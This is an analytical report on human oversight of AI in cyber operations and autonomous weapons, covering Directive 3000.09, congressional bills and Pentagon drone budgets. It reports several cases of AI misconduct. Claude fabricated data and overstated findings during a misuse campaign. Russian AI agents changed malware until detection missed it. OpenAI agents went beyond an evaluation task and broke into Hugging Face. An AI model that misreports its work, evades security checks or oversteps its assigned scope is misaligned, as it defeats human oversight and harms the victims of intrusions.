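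With those times, the fan-out formula gives roughly 20 to 30 intrusions per operator, far more than the few drones a Swarmer crew runs. If someone was always available to answer, removing approval would have made these stages only slightly faster for the attackers, because review took about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time.

The reviews also caught mistakes by the agent, Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account, since it did not name the victims or publish technical traces of the intrusions. Anthropic itself could see only what the group did with Claude.

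The campaign is a problem for any tool-only limit that relies on tasks being bounded. The attackers' software split the operation into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. Someone inspecting one job might reasonably have called it tool use, although the whole system was plainly an agent.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working this way. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical attack is like.

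Attackers have also begun to automate how they adapt to defences. In October 2025, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that people still adapted malware by hand. He wondered whether it would ever evolve by itself. A Russian espionage group has since come close to this. According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified the malware until they no longer did. Getting around a new detection rule used to take attackers days of skilled work, but it may now take this group very little effort. The group was particularly interested in military drones and stole the development software for a drone's vision system.

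Human approval at each stage also depends on the agent staying within the approved stage. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What armed forces delegate, and who approves an attack

These espionage cases probably show more about what states delegate to AI than official statements do, because most military cyber operations are secret. US Cyber Command has an AI task force within its Cyber National Mission Force. The command's 2026 budget request included $5 million for a new AI project whose uses include analysing vulnerabilities and monitoring networks. Army Cyber Command has tested Panoptic Junction, a system that monitors networks for signs of intrusion. Most of this work is detection and diagnosis, which defenders elsewhere already automate.

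Offensive work gets less publicity than defensive work. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, an American start-up that advertises automated operations against hundreds of targets at once. A person could still approve each target, but reviewing 300 targets at two minutes each would take ten hours.

American rules on offensive cyber operations mainly concern which official may authorise them. A 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum that made it easier to delegate this authority to the defence secretary. Congress affirmed the secretary's authority that year and requires notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. The public parts of these rules do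 not specify how many steps software may take by itself once an official has approved the mission.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the 2012 version had a very similar exclusion. A cyber agent therefore needs no senior review under the directive, no matter how many networks it can attack. The laws of war still apply to it, and the armed services have their own rules on which cyber capabilities need a legal review.

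Other states also regulate the decision to attack more closely than they regulate the software. Britain's National Cyber Force says its operations are subject to ministerial approval. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets its police and military enter and disable servers that attackers are using. An independent commission must normally approve this beforehand, but officials can act first and report afterwards if there is no time. There would almost never be time against an attacker who works in seconds, so faster attacks could make acting without prior approval the usual procedure.

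Automatic retaliation is an especially dangerous thing for a state to delegate. In 2014 Snowden told Wired that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect attacks and could retaliate without human involvement. He objected that attackers can disguise where they are. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. Scharre worries more generally about "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre points out that war has no equivalent safeguard.

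A country could reduce this danger by letting software act alone inside its own networks but requiring a person's approval before it acts on anyone else's. Most urgent defensive work, such as isolating machines, happens inside the defender's own networks. The drawback is that defenders could immediately block traffic from an attacker's servers abroad but would have to wait for permission to disable those servers.

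### Where human approval is fast enough

PHP's security team already takes a middle course, using AI to examine problems and leaving the decisions to people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the team uses an OpenAI model to check whether a reported flaw is as serious as its finder believes and to group reports that have the same cause. People then make every verdict and write or review every patch.

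Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports, which were duplicates, could not be reproduced or were not vulnerabilities. If software had changed PHP in response to every report, most of the changes would have been pointless and some might have created new flaws. But the team has a backlog, because AI has made reports easy to write and a person still has to spend time on each one. A team that receives ten reports a week and can judge eight will have a backlog of about 100 after a year.

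Whether people can keep up depends on the task:

| Task | Time available | Time people need | Is approval fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw that attackers have not found | Weeks or months | Hours or days to review a patch | Yes |
| Approving the next stage of a planned intrusion | Usually hours | 2 to 20 minutes | Yes |
| Installing a published fix on an internet-facing server | A day or less for a serious flaw | About a month is typical | Only with preparation |
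| Isolating an intruder | 27 seconds to half an hour or more | About 10 minutes, with an analyst on duty | Sometimes |
| Stopping a fast worm | Seconds | At least a minute | No |

For the last three tasks, people can give permission in advance. A company might allow its software to install critical fixes at once and to isolate any laptop, but not payment servers. It could also let the software cut off no more than 50 of 10,000 machines an hour without further approval, so that a false alarm could disable at most half a per cent of them in that time. This limit would also slow the response to a real worm, so someone would have to be on duty to lift it.

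Isolating a laptop or blocking an address also takes very little intelligence, so narrow software can mostly handle the fastest steps in defence. General-purpose agents are most useful for diagnosing intrusions, finding flaws, writing fixes and planning attacks, tasks that usually leave a person minutes or hours to approve the result. A limit that let narrow software respond alone but required human approval of an agent's main decisions would therefore weaken defence less than the speed of attacks suggests. It would do much more harm if intruders' agents learned to change tactics every few seconds, because fixed rules would then fail and defenders would need agents that adapt as quickly. The fastest breakouts already take less than a minute, but the agent-run intrusions that Anthropic describes in detail took hours.

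A limit on offensive agents would be very hard to verify. The victim of an intrusion sees the same activity on its network whether or not a person approved each stage. Anthropic could estimate how much the Chinese group's agent did alone because the requests passed through its own service, where it could measure their pace and volume. If an armed force runs a model on its own computers, no outside company has those records.

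## Pentagon Directive 3000.09: autonomy allowed after review

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber agents but covers nearly every armed drone, missile and uncrewed vessel that the US military might let choose its own targets. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop, though many people think it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service points out that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy allows the military to develop and use such weapons. Most must first pass a review by senior officials, but some are exempt.

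The mistake dates back to at least 2013, when Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote that the original directive amounted to the world's first moratorium on lethal ones. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, found in 2022 that confusion about the policy was still widespread. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* took the "natural reading" of the directive to be that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The military may have authorised none, but the directive can't confirm that because it only sets out how officials would authorise one.

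### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Judgement is a looser requirement than control. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody has to operate the weapon manually, but people have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. For example, an officer exercises judgement by studying a stretch of the front, concluding that only enemy armour is there and launching a drone to hunt it, even though the drone picks which vehicles to attack.

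American officials left "appropriate" vague on purpose. A 2018 government white paper calls it "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable up to a point, since any single standard would be either impossible for a Phalanx crew to meet or far too lax for someone planning a strike on a bridge.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Without a definition, the rule is also hard to break. If a drone kills the wrong people, its designers can argue that the commander's decision to launch it was all the judgement the situation called for.

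Another, much more concrete clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers can check whether a drone permitted to search a ten-kilometre square for two hours stops at the edge and when the time is up. They have no comparable way to measure whether judgement was appropriate.

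### Which weapons need the senior review

The directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that an operator guides manually. The last exclusion probably applies to an FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand until impact, whether by radio or fibre-optic cable. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons but exempts them from the senior review. It also exempts some autonomous weapons from that review, mainly defensive ones that an operator can stop.

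| Weapon | How the directive classifies it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed warship, with a sailor watching | Supervised defence against equipment | No |
| Interceptors that pick out drones attacking a staffed base, with an operator watching | Supervised defence against equipment | No |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
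| Sentry gun that selects people, with a soldier watching | Autonomous, with human targets | Yes |
| Drone that hunts vehicles in a set area | Autonomous and offensive | Yes |

The exemption for supervised defence applies to attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many weapons at once. The interceptors can be some distance from the base they protect, as long as they belong to the same defensive network. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The United States could therefore skip senior review for interceptor drones that choose which Shaheds to hit, provided an operator could intervene. If jamming cut the operator off, the weapon would no longer fit the exemption very well.

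### Who approves a weapon, and what they check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs a second unanimous approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

In most programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design review, so a team can build and fly prototypes before seeking approval under the directive. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

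At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need results:

- tests in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat the weapon
- proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways nobody intended
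- trained operators, and controls that they can readily understand
- a system for noticing when changes in the environment or in the weapon's use could cause failures
- a completed legal review.

The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as cutting unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds. Proving that an error rate is low takes many trials. A weapon that attacks the wrong thing 1 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials with no mistakes. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy can change the conditions, for example by parking lorries beside tanks.

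In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. The 2012 version was more explicit, stating that a waiver could not remove the legal review.

### Two drones in the process

Suppose an American company sells the army an FPV drone with a tracker like those on Ukrainian drones. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons use terminal guidance towards a chosen target, so the drone doesn't need the senior review as long as its makers don't intend it to select targets in any mode. Officials have to document that conclusion before development and again before fielding. The drone still goes through the ordinary testing and legal review.

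If the company then updates the software so that a drone looks for another target when it loses the first, the drone can attack something nobody selected. The update turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so it needs both senior approvals. The 2012 directive dealt with this case directly by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version drops that sentence, probably because the definitions already lead to the same result.

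A drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for military vehicles and attacks any it finds needs the senior review twice. Its commander cannot make it semi-autonomous by designating every vehicle in the square as one target group. Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bounded a group must be, but under the directive a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not count as a specific target group. Having an operator watch the drone's video would not exempt it either, because the exemption for operator-supervised weapons covers only defence.

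Just Security describes a harder case. Scouts spot a formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because the directive lists a formation as an example of a specific group. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in that time, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 km². The drones may find tanks from a different unit or mistake a farmer's vehicle for a tank.

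The rule on time and area offers a partial answer. If the commander meant to hit tanks in one place, the drones can no longer do what was intended, so they must get further input from an operator or break off. If jamming prevents contact, they must break off, and the brigade's attack fails. A commander who expects this could order a wide search from the start, which would satisfy the rule but make the swarm an autonomous weapon. Military planners therefore have to choose between accepting some failed attacks and going through the review.

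Some drones could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how people use them. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Any weapon with both modes needs the senior review, even if its owners plan to use only the semi-autonomous one. Officials would then have to judge whether the drone's makers "intended" the autonomous mode from documents and software rather than from its behaviour in the field.

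### From the 2012 original to the 2025 waiver law

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Seven years later, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet required the senior review, which means the process had never been tried on a real weapon. The military may have had no use for weapons that needed the review, or the review may have put developers off. Nearly everything the armed forces were buying at the time, including guided missiles and ship defences, fitted an exemption.

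The 2023 revision kept the directive's basic structure but widened the defensive exemptions to include networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles. It also added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise programmes on whether they need a review. The new text defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by "an operator", where the old text had "a human operator". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the edit probably didn't change the definition's meaning.

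Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised the revision within weeks. They want a treaty requiring meaningful human control over every use of force, and they considered reviewing autonomous weapons, with a waiver for urgent cases, inadequate to the danger. In their view, approval of a weapon by officials in Washington cannot replace a person looking at the target.

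Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, said the revision clarified existing policy and stressed that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. He sees the directive as a way to make sure that autonomous weapons work as intended and that people remain responsible for using them. He has long argued that commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't rely on. In a 2015 paper, Horowitz and Paul Scharre listed three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed decisions, they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon's makers have tested it and trained its users. By that account, the directive already contains much of what Human Rights Watch asks for.

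They disagree mainly about when someone has to make the judgement. For a deep-water mine like CAPTOR, someone can make it in advance, and Horowitz's position is persuasive. For a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, the judgement depends on facts that don't exist until the moment of attack, such as who is standing beside the truck. Testing can show how often the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but not whether a bus will be there during a particular attack. Horowitz's point about reliability is also weaker for such a drone, because a commander might accept one that wastes one attack in ten, even if the wasted attacks kill civilians.

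Congress has left the substance of the policy to the Pentagon and asked for information. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws:

- The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
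- The act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, requires notice of any waiver.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the defense secretary 30 days after issuing a waiver to send congressional committees the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the length of the waiver. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. But the 30-day deadline means a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees heard of it, and the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

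### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. Section 3 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth until 3 September, 90 days later, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. By early December, there was still no public report of a new version. If Hegseth had signed one, the 2024 law would have required notice to the defence committees, but not to the public. The 2023 text remains the latest available.

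NSPM-11 does not specify what the update should change, and its general principles could support either loosening or tightening the directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review is an obvious candidate. Yet it also requires all the AI the military adopts to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is searching for targets while its communications are jammed. Taken literally, that definition is stricter than the current directive, and the update would have to explain how an out-of-contact weapon meets it.

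The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This makes the directive more important, because it is the main rule the chain of command would apply.

In a letter, Senator Gallego's office asked Hegseth six questions about the update and requested answers by 26 June. Several concern friendly fire and civilians in countries that host American forces. The most unusual is whether adversaries might deliberately cause an accident. If an enemy could make an American drone misidentify a target even once and kill civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego thus gives a military reason for slow testing.

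The senator also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has anyone assigned to analyse civilian harm, and whether the United States briefs allies on autonomous weapons it fields in or moves through their territory.

### The Senate and House bills

Several members of Congress want to put limits into law, where the Pentagon alone could not remove them. In March, the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) proposed prohibiting three military uses of AI, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Five other senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, according to Just Security. These bills differ considerably in strictness. Kirsten Gillibrand's would bar most fully autonomous weapons, as NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports. Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set requirements for human judgment,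 and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers design and safety.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in its version of the annual defence bill, which it approved 18 to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the text largely follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would write the senior review into law, create a repository of incidents and ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

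Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill's central provision, which would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline overstates the provision, which would ban very little that current policy allows. The bill uses the directive's phrase, and officials have spent years explaining that an autonomous weapon can satisfy it. The provision's value is that no future secretary could drop the requirement without asking Congress. The bill would also require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, which might help investigators after an accident but gives engineers no guidance on what to build.

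The House version goes further in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including software that plans operations or develops targets. The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to a program that just recommends targets to an officer. Bondar and Mande worry about this gap in orchestration software, although guidelines are much weaker than the weapons review they want.

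In July, Representatives Don Beyer, a Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced a separate bill to put human oversight into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Beyer said no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. A rule like that would go well beyond the Senate text.

None of this was law by early December. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50–46 to open debate on its defence bill, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Neither chamber had yet passed a new text dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act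 for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). It includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, so Congress is asking for more autonomy while it debates limits on it.

### Whether reviewers ever refuse

There is no publicly known case of the senior review ending in a refusal, and hardly any public record of it ending in an approval. In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any lethal autonomous weapon. The annual reports that Congress ordered go to the defence committees.

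The review may restrain autonomy even if it never refuses a weapon. Programme managers can ask the working group for advice beforehand, and a manager who hears that a weapon will probably fail review is likely to redesign or drop it before three senior officials have to vote. Others may keep a person in the loop just to avoid the paperwork. If so, the review restrains autonomy mostly in projects that are never submitted, which outsiders cannot count.

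Pentagon leaders previously declined, for safety reasons, to field LOCAAS, an autonomous weapon designed to hunt missile launchers. But they did so without the directive, and when the United States faced no enemy whose jamming or numbers made such a weapon seem necessary. The officials who review weapons now include the heads of research and acquisition, whose main job is to get new systems built and bought. They work under a president who has ordered faster adoption.

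The directive probably slows and documents autonomous weapons more than it stops them. Two reviews, a testing record and the signatures of named officials make a carelessly designed weapon less likely and give investigators a starting point after an accident. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or targets restarts the process, which is a real burden for drone makers who revise their software every few weeks. In a war, officials would cite that burden as the reason for a waiver, and the deputy secretary could grant one without first consulting Congress.

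## From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's purchases are a better guide to how much it wants them. Since 2023, American plans have grown from a few thousand cheap drones to a request for about $54 billion and a new four-star command. However, much of that money would pay for machines that people still fly or aim.

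### What Replicator promised and delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She argued that China's biggest military advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States could offset it with large numbers of uncrewed machines cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon calls such machines "attritable". Replicator was to deliver several thousand of them, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months.

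Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Most were Switchblades, American loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had already struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, so one Switchblade costs as much as at least a hundred of them.

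Part of the problem was how the Pentagon paid for Replicator. Hoping to move faster without "new bureaucracy", Hicks gave it no budget line, so the money came from the armed services. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the services then insisted on their existing contracts, and that a committee of officers, some of whom may have lacked technical expertise, chose the drones. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition.

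Production was slow and expensive too. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive." Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that some of the systems Replicator considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and that the chosen drones worked poorly with the military's command systems. It describes the lack of orchestration software as perhaps the most critical failure.

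Replicator fell short of its target mainly because the Pentagon could not buy and build enough working machines. None of these explanations for the shortfall involves a rule against autonomy.

### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

In late 2025 the Pentagon merged Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), DAWG's director told senators that Russia's Rubicon unit showed the threat the United States faced. Rubicon buys its own drones, develops its own tactics and trains its own operators, and it hunts artillery and supply vehicles behind the front. Marks concluded that organisation matters as much as technology. Rubicon is best known for piloted fibre-optic drones, so its example supports creating a specialised drone force more than it supports letting drones choose their targets.

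DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

That multiple exaggerates the change in American demand, because DAWG was a small office and other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones. The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026, a total of $16.5 billion. The comparable figure for 2027 is about $74.6 billion, four and a half times as much. This comparison is also rough, since the later figure includes some munitions and drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft.

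The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, undersea and ground vehicles | $16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers | $13.53 billion | 25% |
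| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training, personnel, exercises and upkeep | $4.32 billion | 8% |

The software line comes closest to funding delegated decisions. It covers mission control and "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and the software assigns tasks to machines. It is only 8 per cent of the request but 20 times DAWG's entire 2026 budget. The true share could be higher, because some of the vehicles will come with their own autonomy software and the Pentagon has classified further details.

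The published figures also don't separate piloted drones from autonomous ones. The overview lists the whole $53.6 billion as Drone Dominance. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator used that name only for the Pentagon's effort to buy small first-person-view drones, and described DAWG as the lead on larger one-way attack drones. First-person-view drones normally have a pilot, while the larger drones can fly to a target that someone chose before launch, as most Shaheds do.

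### What Congress has granted

Only about $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's budget assumes Congress will pass such a bill, with $350 billion for defence. The Pentagon would have up to five years to commit DAWG's share, which suits technology that changes quickly and means the $54 billion is not a yearly budget.

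The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for DAWG in its 2027 spending bill, less than 2 per cent of the full request. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill also criticised the Pentagon's reliance on reconciliation as "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends adding almost $92 billion to the administration's ordinary request, for priorities that include drones and counter-drone technology. But it insists on steady annual increases and warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash". Both committees were willing to fund drones but objected to how the administration wanted to fund them.

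Neither committee's recommendation is law. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the reconciliation bill's passage was still in doubt in late October, and no report of its passage had appeared by early December. The $54 billion is therefore what the administration wants, and Congress has so far given DAWG an amount closer to the $225.9 million.

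### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The plans for a headquarters also grew during 2026. CSIS reported that in April Hegseth promised Congress a "sub-unified command", which would sit beneath an existing command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposed a command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Around the start of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, reporting directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, in *Under new management*).

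On 30 September Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, with "service-like authorities". That phrase probably means powers like those of Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment and trains its own people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an interim team, Project Agincourt, that has a year to prepare for the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. The services are also creating career paths for troops who specialise in robotics, which Replicator never provided.

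A memo of 30 November set the timetable, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

- By 4 December 2026, guidance to the forces and instructions to the services on robotics careers
- By 31 December, talks with Congress on the command's proposed powers
- By 7 January 2027, the nomination of a commander
- By 1 October 2027, initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin some of its work.

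A new command of this kind needs legislation, according to Vincent. If Congress doesn't provide it, the memo allows Hegseth to "delegate available authorities as necessary". He could create a working headquarters that way, but he can only delegate powers the department already has, and a later secretary could take them back.

The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Despite the command's name, remotely piloted drones alone could accomplish this mission if they were cheap and plentiful enough.

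### What the Carnegie study found

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, asked why the military is slow to adopt AI, using autonomous drones as the test case. The study drew on Steckler's service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. Steckler sorted the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and considered how each would change in a total war with a rival such as China.

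| Barrier | An example from the study | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Largely removes it |
| Bureaucratic | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Largely removes it |
| Cultural | In 2016 a general warned against taking money from crewed aircraft for drones | Removes it after a difficult start |
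| Industrial | Batteries, rare earths and basic chips come from China | Raises output, but leaves some shortages |
| Technical | Object detection is about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Helps, but cannot guarantee a solution |
| Testing | A robotic helicopter took six years from first flight to clearance for operations | Speeds it up, but a minimum standard remains |
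| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis | Leaves much of the difficulty |
| Oversight | Pilots waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Shortens some waits, but people keep the authority |

A serious enough threat would overcome political, bureaucratic and cultural resistance. Ukrainian leaders were sceptical of first-person-view drones until troops at the front needed them. Industrial shortages could last for years, but they limit piloted drones just as much as autonomous ones.

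The technical, testing and oversight barriers apply more specifically to delegation, because they come from doubts about whether a machine will do the right thing. A drone has to distinguish a working tank from a wrecked one and a soldier from a civilian, while the enemy uses decoys and smoke. Ukraine can skip much of the usual testing on cheap piloted drones. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This approach is much more dangerous if the faulty part chooses whom to attack. Steckler notes that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 despite its growing supply of autonomous technology, and takes this as a sign that people still outperform the machines.

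Distrust and unreliability need different remedies. The warship's captain was unsure about using the AI system in combat, and Steckler blames missing doctrine and training. If the software worked, better training might have been enough, but training can't help a drone that misidentifies its targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon made these cases harder to tell apart by ordering cuts of nearly 74 per cent to its testing office's staff and 80 per cent to the office's budget. Officials who wanted faster adoption may have slowed it, since commanders have less reason to trust a weapon that nobody has tested properly.

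The study's longest example is about a drone with very little autonomy. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, whose squadron flew the two together, treats this mainly as a failure of military culture. But the crews also had good reason to reject a poor machine that their superiors insisted on. A new command can order units to take autonomous drones, but it may have the same trouble getting units to use them.

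Neither the eight categories nor the interviews can show how much each barrier matters. The technical findings may also become outdated quickly as small computers and AI models improve. Steckler writes that all uncrewed systems still need at least one human pilot, but the later Russian V2Us seem to contradict this, since they were found without any link to an operator. Still, Replicator's record fits well with the broader finding that money and urgency can produce large numbers of drones much sooner than they can make those drones reliable enough to act alone.

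### Uncrewed machines with people in charge

The weapons the Pentagon has bought so far leave most lethal decisions to people. The operator of a Switchblade watches its video, picks the target and can call off the attack. The Shrike 10 Fiber, a Ukrainian drone that its operator controls through a fibre-optic cable until impact, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition for cheap attack drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points ahead of the next entry, according to Steckler.

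LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, is more autonomous because it flies to its target without a pilot. Its maker won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and LUCAS flew in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later, so American procurement can be fast. Defense One reports that Shield AI will add its Hivemind software to the drones. People will still choose the targets if the software only helps the drones coordinate their flight, but the drones will need senior review if it lets them look for new targets.

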